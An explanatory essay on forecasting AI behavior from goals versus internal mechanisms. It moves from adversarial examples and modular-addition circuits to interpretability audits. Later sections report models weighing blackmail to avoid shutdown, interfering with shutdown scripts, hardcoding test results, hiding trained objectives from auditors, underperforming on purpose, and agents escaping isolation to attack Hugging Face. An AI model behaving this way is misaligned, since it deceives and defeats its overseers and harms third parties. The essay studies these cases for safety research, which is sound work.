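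An image made to fool one network often fools others with different designs and training images, and they often give it the same wrong label. Such networks would be unlikely to share so many random quirks, so adversarial examples probably don't just exploit quirks that a network picked up from its training images, as many researchers first assumed.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that the networks were detecting real patterns. They distinguished robust features, which remain useful for labeling an image after small changes to it, from non-robust features, which are also useful but can be reversed by a small change. People can't make sense of the non-robust features.

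Ilyas and colleagues trained networks only on adversarial images, such as a photograph of a dog that has been altered so that a network classifies it as a cat, and that is labeled "cat". To a person, these images would look mislabeled. Yet the trained networks classified new, ordinary photographs well, so they must have learned something from the alterations that also occurs in real pictures. When the researchers instead removed non-robust features (the patterns that such alterations exploit) from the training images, the resulting networks were harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary photographs.

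Some later work limits the claim. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether these patterns are as useful as the natural features of images. If they were, it argues, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) argues that some adversarial images don't use such features directly and are "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights. An image that exploits a shared pattern should fool other networks more often than one that exploits a blind spot.

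### Lens flares and clouds

In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner (2020) argues that a pattern can be useful for prediction without being a real feature of the thing it predicts, and calls such patterns artifacts. A lens flare in a photograph, for example, is a good guide to where the light came from, so it isn't noise. But the flare wasn't in the scene, and its appearance depends on the lens as well as the light.

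Non-robust features might be artifacts of the way networks process images, or they might be real features that people can't perceive. Some birds have an extra type of color-detecting cell and can see contrasts in plumage that looks plain to most people. Buckner therefore thinks it is too early to dismiss non-robust features just because people can't see them. He suggests checking whether very different methods find the same feature, and whether changing the feature changes anything else in the world.

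A forecaster can use an artifact as long as conditions stay the same. For example, lens flares will keep showing where the sun was until the photographer changes the lens. A forecaster who doesn't know whether a network relies on artifacts should be less confident about how it will handle images from a new camera, even if it has correctly labeled thousands from the old one.

Some adversarial images also make more sense to people than one might expect. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2018) showed people nonsense images that networks confidently label as ordinary objects, and asked them which of several labels a computer would choose. For most of the images, people picked the computer's label more often than chance. Zhou and Firestone suggest that networks respond to what things look like much as people do, but can't distinguish what something looks like from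 what it is. A person can say that a cloud looks like a rabbit and still know that it is a cloud, but a network that can only answer with one label has no way to make that distinction.

This is good evidence that whether an image seems like nonsense depends partly on how people are asked about it. But people might not have thought of those labels without a list to choose from, and the changes to the panda photograph are still invisible. Buckner describes another experiment in which altered images apparently fooled people who had very little time to look.

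### Illusions and seizures

Some people may take these cases as proof that networks never act for reasons. They might argue that no belief or wish could explain why ChatGPT answered "distribute", so something else must have caused that answer. The same network produces all of its sensible answers, so perhaps reasons play no part in those either.

The same argument would show that people never act for reasons. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make them look unequal, even to someone who has just measured them. In people with photosensitive epilepsy, flashing light can set off a seizure. We explain the illusion by how vision works and the seizure by abnormal brain activity, but nobody concludes from either that the person had no reasons for their other actions.

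Buckner gives a milder example from his own life. When he cycled through a forest in Germany on sunny days, he regularly saw the jagged blind spot of a migraine aura, probably because of sunlight flickering through the trees. Nobody could have predicted the aura from his beliefs or wishes, but his wish to go cycling would have been a good guide to where he went.

Glitch tokens resemble seizures and auras because an unusual input disrupts the system. Images that exploit non-robust features are more like illusions, because the network is using patterns that usually help it. Both failures show that some of the system's behavior has causes that aren't reasons, as is also true of people, but they don't show that those causes affect all of its behavior.

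The comparison with a seizure is weakest for strings that stop a chatbot from refusing. A seizure interrupts what a person is doing, whereas the chatbot may go on to help with the request competently and fluently. The closest human equivalent would be a pattern of flickering light that made an honest accountant start forging invoices skillfully. As far as anyone knows, no such pattern exists. If one did, we would still predict the forgeries from what the accountant knew about invoices, but we would rely much less on her honesty.

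People can also often find out that something has gone wrong, for example by measuring the lines in an optical illusion or learning from a witness that they had a seizure. But Land and Bartolo found that after the older OpenAI models misread a glitch token, the models couldn't distinguish their own wrong output from the user's input.

Networks may have far more of these weaknesses than people do. But a program can test a copy of a network on millions of inputs, and nobody can do that to a person, so we don't know what such a search would find in a human brain.

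The argument that networks never act for reasons is stronger for image classifiers, because they get some answers right by using the same patterns that mislead them. Ilyas and colleagues found that classifiers were less accurate when trained on images without those patterns. So a classifier that correctly labels a panda may be relying partly on something other than the black ears and white face.

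To find out whether a chatbot's sensible answers depend on the reasons a person would give, researchers have to test those answers. Suppose a user asks for a dinner recipe and mentions a nut allergy. A researcher could change the allergy to shellfish, reword it or move it to an earlier message, and check each time whether the ingredients suit the stated allergy. If they do across hundreds of requests, a forecaster can rely on the allergy to predict the next recipe, even if the chatbot still can't repeat "SolidGoldMagikarp".

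## Choosing a level of internal description

A researcher can test a chatbot from the outside by changing the allergy in a recipe request. If she has the weights, she can also look inside for the steps that lead from the allergy to the ingredients, but she must first choose a level of description. Three descriptions could all be true of the same network but support different predictions: "it leaves out whatever the user is allergic to", "it checks each ingredient against the allergy" and "these forty neurons become active".

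### A cash register at three levels

In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels for describing any system that processes information. The computational level covers what the system computes and why. The algorithmic level covers how it represents its inputs and outputs, and what steps it takes from one to the other. The implementation level covers how physical parts carry out those steps.

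One of Marr's examples is a cash register, which computes addition. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, explain why in terms of what shoppers expect. The order in which a cashier rings up the goods shouldn't change the total, and addition has this property. (So does multiplication, but a register that multiplied prices would make the whole purchase free whenever it included one free item.)

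Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, point out that Marr placed the choice between Arabic, Roman and binary numerals at the algorithmic level. One cash register might add decimal digits from the right and carry the tens, while another works in binary. At the implementation level, either could be made of metal wheels or transistors.

It is tempting to pair Marr's three levels with Dennett's three stances, but the match is loose:

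| Marr's level | Cash register | Closest stance | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computational | Adds prices, as shoppers expect | Intentional | A register can add without believing or wanting anything |
| Algorithmic | Adds digits and carries the tens | Design | The design stance also covers what the whole machine is for |
| Implementation | Wheels turn or transistors switch | Physical | Physics also applies to a register that no longer computes anything |

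A level is a kind of question about a system, whereas a stance is a set of assumptions for predicting it. Anyone describing a system at any of the three levels assumes that it processes information. The physical stance doesn't require that assumption, so someone can use it to predict how fast a cash register will fall from a window without mentioning the sums it does.

Unlike the intentional stance, the computational level doesn't require attributing beliefs to a network. McCoy and colleagues made forecasts from GPT-4's training objective without attributing beliefs to the model, and Ku and colleagues count these forecasts as computational-level analysis.

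The design stance can work at any of the three levels. A forecaster using it might rely on what the register is for, how it carries, or what a single switch is meant to do.

In *Cognitive Science as Reverse Engineering* (1994), Dennett compared his own scheme with Marr's levels and with the work of the computer scientist Allen Newell, whose "knowledge level" describes a system by its knowledge and goals. A student's summary, Cattell's *Re* (2001), quotes the comparison. All three men wanted to specify the function a system computes independently of the other levels, and Dennett called this "the knowledge level or intentional level". They also assumed that each part of a mind has a specifiable function, and treated psychology as reverse engineering.

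Dennett put the intentional stance beside Marr's computational level because both let people describe what a system does before they know how it does it. Despite this similarity, not every computed function is a belief or a goal. According to Edvaldsson, a student, Dennett thought "computational" was a misleading name for Marr's top level. Dennett also objected that Marr's approach "over-idealizes the design problem".

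### Adding on a circle

Researchers have described one small network at several of these levels in unusual detail. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to add modulo 113. In this arithmetic, numbers start again at 0 after 112, much as hours on a clock start again after 12, so 100 + 50 gives 150 − 113 = 37.

The network's function maps two numbers and an equals sign to a probability for each of the 113 possible answers. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, and it eventually got nearly all the others right too.

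"It adds" slightly overstates what the network does. The network receives the numbers as 113 unrelated symbols, so nothing in the input shows that 50 comes after 49. A blog post, *Competence, Computation, and Mechanistic Levels*, criticizes Marr for switching freely between numbers and the numerals for them. The distinction matters here because someone told that the network adds numbers might expect it to handle 113 + 5, but it has no symbol for 113.

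**The algorithm.** The network treats each number as a position on a circle. It gives the number n the angle

angle = 360° × k × n / 113

where k is a whole number called the frequency. The network in the main experiment relied on five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At a frequency of 14, and leaving out full turns, the angle for 100 is 140.2° and the angle for 50 is 70.1°. Together they make 210.3°, which is the angle for 37.

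The network represents an angle by its cosine and sine, so it can't simply add two angles. Instead, it combines the cosines and sines according to two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

It then compares the result with the angle z of each possible answer:

cos(x + y − z) = cos(x + y) cos z + sin(x + y) sin z

This score is 1 for the correct answer and lower for every other. But one frequency isn't enough to separate the answers clearly. At a frequency of 14, the angle for 45 is only 3.2° from the angle for 37, so 45 scores 0.998. The network therefore adds up the scores from all five frequencies. If they counted equally, three of the possible answers to 100 + 50 would score as follows:

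| Frequency | 37 | 38 | 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.998 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.37 | −0.99 |
| 41 | 1 | −0.65 | 0.82 |
| 42 | 1 | −0.69 | 0.99 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.97 | −0.42 |
| Total | 5 | −1.97 | 1.40 |

The trained network weights some frequencies more than others, but the principle is the same. Only the correct answer gets a high score at every frequency, so it receives nearly all the probability.

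**The weights.** The network has about 227,000 weights. The embedding weights turn each number into cosines and sines. The attention heads, which bring together information from the two numbers, and the 512 neurons then compute the cosine and sine of the combined angle. For 433 of the neurons, a formula with a single frequency accounts for more than 85 percent of the variation in their activity, and 44 of these work at a frequency of 14. The remaining weights turn the neurons' activity into a score for each answer.

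The same weights could run on a laptop's processor or on a graphics chip in a data center. A complete description of the chip would cover the memory cells that hold the weights, the circuits that multiply and add, and the electricity they use, but it need not mention angles or sums.

### What each description predicts

| Description | What it helps predict | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Answers to new sums | The effects of damage inside the network |
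| Algorithm | Which frequencies matter, and the kind of errors that follow if some are lost | Which neurons to remove |
| Weights | The exact scores for any sum, and the effect of changing any weight | What other networks that add will have in common with this one |
| Chip | Speed, power use and breakdowns | What the calculation is for |

The function is enough to predict the network's answer to 100 + 50, without any trigonometry. But this prediction assumes that the network has learned the function. For roughly the first 10,000 passes through the training sums, it hadn't. It soon answered those sums perfectly, but it had memorized them and still got most others wrong. Then its accuracy on new sums rose to almost 100 percent, a late jump that researchers call grokking. Anyone who had inferred from its perfect training score that it could add would have been wrong about most of its earlier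 answers to new sums.

Knowing the algorithm helps predict what happens when someone interferes with the network. Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies from the network's scores one at a time, and its log loss rose significantly each time. When they removed everything except the five, the loss fell by 70 percent. When they blocked the route by which the neurons pass on the cosines and sines at these frequencies, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers equal probability.

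The arithmetic also supports a more specific prediction. If only the frequency of 14 survived, 29 and 45 would be nearly as probable as 37, and most mistakes would be off by a multiple of 8. Someone who knew only that the network adds would have no reason to expect this pattern of mistakes.

Knowing the algorithm also lets researchers detect progress that doesn't show in the network's answers. Nanda and colleagues measured how much the network relied on its five frequencies over the course of training. The rotation mechanism formed gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, while performance on new sums stayed poor. Performance improved only when weight decay removed the memorized answers.

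This has two weaknesses as a forecasting method. The researchers knew which frequencies to measure because they had already studied the finished network, and they acknowledge that they could not have predicted when the jump would come. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) used the algorithm to predict in advance that a network with less freedom to memorize answers in other ways would skip the long memorizing phase. It reports that restricting networks this way sped up learning.

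Other networks that add may not use the same algorithm. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites evidence that different training settings can lead to qualitatively different mechanisms, but proposes a more abstract algorithm that these mechanisms share. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) mentions algorithms that don't use trigonometric identities, found in models without attention. However, *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports that a very different kind of network, trained to produce an image of the answer, did use these identities. Rotations are therefore a good first guess for a new network that adds, but the guess has to be checked.

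A researcher can also miss an algorithm by describing the network in the wrong terms. Networks that multiply modulo a prime number seemed to use nearly every frequency, so their method looked much messier than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found that it looked this way because researchers had analyzed the networks with a tool suited to addition.

Modulo a prime, every number except zero is a power of one well-chosen number, and multiplying two powers means adding their exponents. Modulo 7, for instance, 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴, so 2 × 4 is 3⁶, which is 1. When the researchers arranged the numbers by exponent, a few frequencies were again enough, and they found that the networks were adding exponents on a circle. Failing to find a simple pattern in a network's activations is therefore only weak evidence that no simple algorithm is there.

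### Where circuits belong

A circuit is a group of connected units in a network that together produce some behavior. Researchers disagree about where circuits belong among Marr's levels. Ku and colleagues put artificial neurons and circuits at the implementation level. They put methods based on behavior at the algorithmic level. One such method is studying a model's systematic errors, much as psychologists infer mental processes from people's mistakes.

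*The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) places the algorithms that researchers recover from circuits at the algorithmic level. It describes implementation as the "physical or software medium" in which a system runs.

The adding network suggests that studying circuits can show both what algorithm a network uses and where its weights implement it. This network adds angles at five frequencies, and a particular group of 44 neurons handles the frequency of 14. Another network could use the same algorithm with different neurons, so a forecaster can apply the finding about the algorithm to a new network more safely than the finding about the neurons.

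Hamrick and Mohamed take a third approach, applying the levels to the learning process. In their example, as Davies and Khakzar describe it, a network learns from rewards. The computational level is the task of choosing actions that earn the most reward, the algorithmic level is the procedure that trains the network, and the implementation level includes the architecture and training settings. Davies and Khakzar object that these descriptions leave out what the trained network represents and what steps it has learned.

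The learning process is still worth describing. At that level, the adding network's algorithm is its training method, including weight decay. Nanda and colleagues found that the network took much longer to generalize with less weight decay, and never did so without weight decay or a similar constraint. When they gave it enough of the sums, it learned without the long delay. Nobody could work out these results from the rotations alone. The three classifications conflict much less once each writer says whether the levels apply to the training or to the trained network.

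The word "implementation" is also confusing in a more practical way. Ku and colleagues define it as the physical realization of a system's representations and processes, but apply it to "weights and units", which aren't physical parts in the way transistors are. The LibreTexts textbook chapter *Levelling the Field* avoids some of this confusion by adding a level for the architecture between the algorithm and the physical parts.

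If an engineer reports that the adding network gives 45 for 100 + 50 because of "a fault in the implementation", the report should specify whether the fault is in the weights or the hardware. A fault in the weights should produce the same error when someone copies them to another machine, and more training might remove it. If the chip is faulty, the error should disappear on another machine, and more training would be a poor remedy.

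### Whether one level can replace the others

Bechtel and Shagrir argue that no level makes another redundant. In one of their examples, a network in the brain integrates signals about the eye's velocity to work out where the eye should be. It integrates, rather than multiplying or factorizing, because an eye's change in position is the integral of its velocity. A researcher who looked only at the neurons would miss this fact about the eye.

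The algorithmic level contributes patterns of organization that work whatever the parts are made of. For example, Bechtel and Shagrir describe pairs of components in cells that inhibit each other. Such a pair can act as a switch that needs a strong signal to turn on and then stays on until the signal drops much lower. Researchers can establish this without knowing what the components are, but they still have to study the real parts, because not all parts meet the conditions for the pattern to work and many details of the behavior depend on which parts are used.

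The philosophers Gualtiero Piccinini and Carl Craver object that accounts at the two higher levels are sketches of a mechanism, which a full account of its parts and organization will eventually fill in. If they are right, the sketches would add nothing once researchers had the full account.

This objection is stronger for a trained network than for a brain, because researchers have every weight and connection. A computer can use them to produce all 12,769 answers. The weights also, in a sense, already contained the algorithm, since Nanda and colleagues worked it out largely by studying them.

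Bechtel and Shagrir answer that without general patterns of organization, researchers would have to simulate each mechanism separately and could explain its behavior only by pointing to the simulation. The adding network supports this. Its weights determined from the start which errors would follow if it lost four of its frequencies, but the reason for errors in multiples of 8 becomes clear only in terms of angles. The objection does show that a higher-level description may add no facts beyond those the weights determine, but such a description can still be the only form in which a person can use those facts.

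Their argument is also about explaining a system, but a forecaster often needs only one level. For example, someone who wants only the answer to 100 + 50 can ignore the algorithm, the weights and the chip.

A system that nobody designed may not have neat levels at all. Chirimuuta, in *Artifacts and levels of abstraction*, argues that the idea of explaining the brain at distinct levels depends on comparing it with things people engineered, especially the digital computer. Gesell and De Brigard (2018), in *The Discontinuity of Levels in Cognitive Science*, argue that dividing a person's abilities into simpler and simpler tasks may not lead to the same parts as grouping neurons together. If it doesn't, it may be impossible to connect an account of someone's beliefs with an account of how their brain works.

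In the adding network, the algorithm mostly matches the arrangement of the neurons. It needs calculations at five frequencies, and most of the neurons fall into five groups, one for each frequency. But 79 of the 512 neurons fit this scheme less well, and understanding even this tiny, single-task network took a lot of manual work. A researcher examining a chatbot's internals may find that the circuit for checking allergies also helps with an unrelated task, such as editing a guest list. She would then predict better by considering what the circuit does in both tasks than by treating it as just an allergy circuit.

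## Whether internal mechanisms or goals better forecast frontier models

People who study frontier models, the most capable models of their time, disagree about whether forecasts based on internal mechanisms or on goals deserve more trust. For example, one researcher might find the circuit that a chatbot uses to check recipes for allergens, while another might just assume that the chatbot wants to keep the user safe. Both can use what they have to forecast the chatbot's next recipe.

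### Two claims that could both be false

The first claim is that reading a model's internals (its weights and activations) will predict its behavior in new situations better than attributing goals to it. The second is that attributing goals currently predicts it better.

These claims conflict only if they concern the same models, the same questions and the same date. Someone who expects internal methods to predict better in ten years can still accept the second claim today. Both claims could also be false, since each method might predict better on different questions, or a simple count of past behavior might predict better than both.

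Forecasting is also different from explaining. If a coding agent fakes a test result, one engineer might find the internal features that led it to do so, and another might conclude from its written reasoning that it wanted to pass. Most of the evidence for either approach comes from after-the-fact explanations like these.

### Tracing circuits in Claude

Circuit tracing follows a model's intermediate steps on a single prompt. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. A single neuron in a language model often has several unrelated functions, so the researchers trained a more readable stand-in for the neurons, made of 30 million "features". Only a few features are active at a time, and many match a concept people can name, such as Texas. For each prompt, the researchers graphed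 which features strengthened or weakened others on the way to the next token. They then suppressed some of those features in the original model to see whether its output changed as the graph implied.

Claude completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce "Austin". The graph also links Dallas directly to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, Claude answered "Sacramento".

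The researchers had labeled and grouped the features before measuring the effects, so their account was closer to a forecast than to an after-the-fact explanation, but it applied to a model with altered activations. Anyone who assumed that Claude knew the capital of Texas would easily have predicted that the unaltered model would answer "Austin".

Tracing is more useful where Claude's method differs from a person's. To add 36 and 59, Claude uses two sets of features in parallel. One estimates the sum at about 92, and the other uses the 6 and the 9 to get the last digit, 5. Together they give 95. When the researchers asked how it got the answer, Claude described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. A forecaster who believed this would expect Claude to make a schoolchild's mistakes, such as forgetting to carry and getting 85. The two-part method could also give 105 if the estimate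 came out too high, and it would be easy to test whether Claude makes that mistake.

The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active in text that contains no sums. In one citation, it helped Claude predict that volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared in 1995, because the journal's volume number is the number of years since 1959. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, Claude predicted 1998. Someone who considered only Claude's goals would not have predicted that changing an addition feature would also change the year in a citation.

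Tracing also suggested when Claude is likely to make things up. When Claude replies as the assistant, features for being unable to answer are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. Claude therefore declines to guess which sport the unfamiliar "Michael Batkin" plays. It should be more likely to invent an answer when the name is familiar but it can't recall the fact. Lindsey and colleagues found some evidence that this happened when they asked Claude to name a paper by a particular author. A forecaster who assumed only that Claude wants to be honest would have no reason to expect it to invent more about familiar people than unfamiliar ones.

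These examples are a biased sample. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a small part of what the model was doing. Suppose a forecaster used that insight to answer a quarter of yes-or-no questions with 95 percent accuracy and guessed 50–50 on the rest. Her expected log loss would be 0.57 nats per question. A forecaster who attributed goals to the model and had a 75 percent chance of being right on each question would do about as well, with a loss of 0.56.

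Researchers have to run a model on a prompt before they can graph the mechanism it used, and by then they can read its answer. The graph helps them forecast the model's behavior only if the same mechanism operates on prompts they haven't run.

### Words a model is ready to say

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026, introduces a tool that is easier to apply to many prompts. The "Jacobian lens" turns an activation into a list of words that the model is disposed to say, now or later. For an activation h at some layer, the words get the scores

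scores = softmax(W · norm(J h))

J is a matrix that describes how a small change at that layer affects the model's last layer, averaged over a thousand ordinary prompts. W is the matrix the model uses to turn its last layer into a score for each token. The function norm rescales the numbers, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Averaging over many prompts removes the effects of any one context and leaves the words that such an activation generally makes more likely.

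In one example, a user mentions having taken 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and adds that the pain is gone. While the model is still processing that sentence, the lens shows "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING". With a normal dose of 1,000 milligrams, it shows "safe". A forecaster could use these words to predict whether the reply would contain a warning, but could also predict this by assuming that the assistant knows about overdoses and wants to prevent them.

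The lens is less reliable for predicting what the model will do about such thoughts. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a fictional scenario in which it could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. Before the reply began, the words in the lens included "leverage", "threatening" and "murder", but the model attempted no blackmail in 180 runs on six versions of the scenario. It had apparently represented an option that it didn't take, so someone who read these words as a plan would have made the wrong prediction.

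The lens also showed "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers removed a set of such words from the activations, Sonnet called the scenario a test in 3 percent of runs, down from 71 percent, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. If the true blackmail rate is 7 percent whenever the model takes the situation to be real, a forecaster who put the chance at 7 percent would have an expected log loss of 0.25 nats per case. One who had seen only the original runs and put it at 0.5 percent would have an expected loss of 0.38.

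This is a good result for internal methods, because the original outputs contained no blackmail. However, the model had often written that it was being tested, and someone who attributed that belief to the model could have suspected that it would behave worse without the belief. The experiment gave better evidence that the belief affected the model's behavior, although a model with parts of its activations removed may not behave like an intact one that has been fooled into thinking it isn't being tested.

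In another experiment, the researchers identified which of two outcomes Sonnet preferred, then wrote the start of its reply so that it chose the other. The word "BUT" appeared strongly in the lens, as if the model were about to object, yet in 88 percent of cases it went on to argue for the option it had ranked lower. When the researchers started the reply with a factual error instead, "BUT" was much weaker, but the model nearly always corrected itself or stopped. A forecaster who took a stronger "BUT" to mean a likelier objection would have wrongly expected the model to object more often to the choice than to the error.

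In its most forward-looking test, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* uses a theory of how the model reasons to predict an effect of training. If a model reasons silently with representations of things it might say, then training it to say something different when interrupted should change what it does when uninterrupted. The researchers interrupted unfinished tasks by asking Claude Haiku 4.5 to reflect, and trained it only on reflections that applied ethical principles. Its behavior on uninterrupted tasks improved, and removing the new ethical concepts from its activations largely reversed the improvement.

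This prediction about behavior came before the result, which is rare in interpretability. But predicting from goals might have given the same answer, since a teacher who gets pupils to explain why cheating is wrong also hopes they will cheat less. The result therefore supports the theory but doesn't show that it forecasts better than predicting from goals.

### From insecure code to general misbehavior

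Internal features have also helped explain a case where the obvious forecast from training failed. Betley and colleagues, in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), trained models to write insecure code without warning the user. The models then sometimes gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to code, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Someone forecasting from the training examples would have expected little besides bad code.

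In *Persona features control emergent misalignment* (2025), researchers including a team at OpenAI looked for the cause with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that represents a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a long list. People then try to name the features. Some of the features that became more active after the narrow training were associated with morally questionable characters. Strengthening the most important one made an ordinary model misbehave, and weakening it made a misbehaving model behave better. Training the model to write insecure code had apparently also brought out a kind of character.

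Features of this kind could give early warning of misbehavior. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a model first trained on documents about cheating in coding tasks and then rewarded for solving such tasks. It learned to cheat and began misbehaving in other ways it had not been trained to. On 40 ordinary coding prompts, the lens showed words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick" at the start of the model's replies, and essentially none of them for a comparison model. The words already appeared after the training on documents, before the model had received any reward for cheating.

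That order of events is what a forecaster would hope for, but the researchers chose the list of words knowing what the model had become. To make a forecast, they would need to keep the list unchanged, apply it to new partly trained models, and predict which will later misbehave and how often.

### Setbacks for tools that look inside

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that probes built on sparse autoencoder features were worse than a simpler method at detecting harmful intent in users' requests, especially when the requests were unlike the training examples. The simpler method is a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a number learned from labeled examples and adds up the results. The team decided to give sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

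So the internal method that people could read was the worse predictor. A linear probe may forecast well without describing any mechanism, but it is limited to the question it was trained to answer. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) points out that a probe can help determine whether a model has a misaligned objective, but not what that objective is.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), an auditing benchmark, is the closest thing to a direct comparison of tools. It consists of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and was trained not to confess it. Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each version by chatting with it, usually with one extra tool, and made ten guesses about the hidden behavior. An investigation succeeded if any guess was right.

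| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue many plain texts | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages in many conversations | 53.2% |
| Supplying the first words of many replies | 51.6% |
| Shifting activations toward honesty | 22.3% |

The first three tools in the table need no access to activations. Internal tools helped on the easiest group of models, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. On models given the more effective training against confession, the investigator did slightly worse with internal tools than with chat alone.

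Sparse autoencoders were of little use overall, though they helped in one case. The investigator found a model's hidden bias against AI regulation in one of 16 attempts with chat alone and in eight of 16 with an autoencoder. It found the bias in 15 attempts when it could supply the first words of many of the model's replies. Another model cheated on programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. The autoencoder showed features for competitive programming, but the investigator didn't work out what they meant.

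Other studies favor internal tools more. Sheshadri and colleagues cite one in which people who could see only the models' outputs couldn't tell which models were deliberately underperforming. In another, comparing a model's activations before and after additional training showed what that training was about better than asking the model did. *AuditBench* also covers only 14 behaviors, and its main results come from a single base model, which was well behind the frontier by 2026.

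Its results don't show that goals forecast better than mechanisms, either. Looking at outputs isn't the same as attributing goals, and looking at activations isn't the same as describing a mechanism:

| Evidence | Forecast from a mechanism | Forecast from a goal or trait |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Its sums are often off by exactly ten, so it probably works out the last digit separately | It praised every essay, so it will praise the next one |
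| Activations | Changing the 6 + 9 feature will change the year in a citation | It represents "secretly" as it starts to code, so it may hide something |

*AuditBench* compares the rows of this table, but the two claims are mostly about its columns. Most of the hidden behaviors are traits or goals, and an investigator has to guess one of them even when using an autoencoder.

### The model that pleased its graders

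The best evidence for forecasting from goals comes from a model that researchers deliberately gave a goal. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model on invented documents about reward models, the networks that score replies during post-training. According to the documents, reward models have odd biases, such as scoring recipes higher when they include chocolate. The researchers then rewarded the language model for exploiting some of these biases but not others.

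The model also began to exploit the unrewarded biases. One of these favored poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. When Lindsey and colleagues asked the finished model for a one-line poem, it added such a verse about 85 percent of the time. A forecaster who supposed that the model believed the documents and wanted to please reward models would have predicted both the chocolate and the verse, while one who knew only which habits had earned rewards would have predicted only the chocolate.

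The model had also learned to keep its objective secret. Four teams who didn't know the objective tried to discover it, and three succeeded. The unsuccessful team could only query the model, whereas the others also had its weights and training data. This suggests that more access helps, but it doesn't show how much examining the model's internals contributed, because a team could learn a great deal by searching the training documents for the biases.

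Lindsey and colleagues later traced circuits in this model and found a feature for the biases that was active in all 100 short conversations they tried, but in only one of the same texts without the conversation format. When they suppressed the bias features, the probability of starting the extra verse fell from about 48 to 12 percent. Here the internal evidence supports the goal forecast, because the same features contributed to several behaviors that the goal explains.

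When asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate", but unlike the verses about poems, this answer came mostly by a route that didn't involve the bias features. Training seems to have created a simple habit alongside the general goal. If someone convinced the model that reward models no longer rewarded either chocolate or verses about poems, a forecast based only on the goal would be that both behaviors disappear. The circuits suggest that the chocolate answer would persist longer. This is tentative, because suppressing the bias features was still enough to change the soup answer to "vegetables".

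The Jacobian lens also found a trace of the objective. At the start of replies to ordinary prompts, including "What is 17 times 23?", the words "reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 words. They never appeared in a comparison model. An auditor who didn't know the objective would have had to pick these two words out from others such as "assistant" and "chat", so this is better evidence that the objective is visible than that they would have noticed it.

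### Self-preservation or unclear instructions

Observers can easily attribute the wrong goal when two goals lead to the same action. In 2025, Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI behavior, reported that some models interfered with a shutdown script so they could finish a set of math problems. Many readers concluded that the models wanted to survive.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind considered a more mundane explanation, that the models wanted to finish the problems and had received conflicting instructions. Telling the models that the shutdown takes priority over the problems shouldn't remove their reason to resist if they want to survive, but it should lead them to allow the shutdown if they are trying to follow instructions. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda clarified the prompt in this way, the resistance disappeared.

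They tested the rival goals with a new prompt, and the more mundane goal predicted the result. The finding applies only to the models and setting they tested. Palisade later reported that several models sometimes interfered even when the instructions told them not to, so a forecaster shouldn't assume that unclear wording explains every case.

Smith and colleagues recommend the same general approach for deception, which is to put the model in closely related situations, try to change its beliefs, and see whether its actions change accordingly. They illustrate this with a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. If it keeps whining when its owner is plainly skeptical, it has probably just learned that whining opens doors. A forecaster has more reason to attribute a plan to the dog if it adapts to what its owner seems to believe.

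### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on tasks that required them to break into software through a specified weakness. About 1,200 of the agents, which were supposed to be isolated, found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Investigators from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research examined the agents' messages and written reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents seemed to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked.

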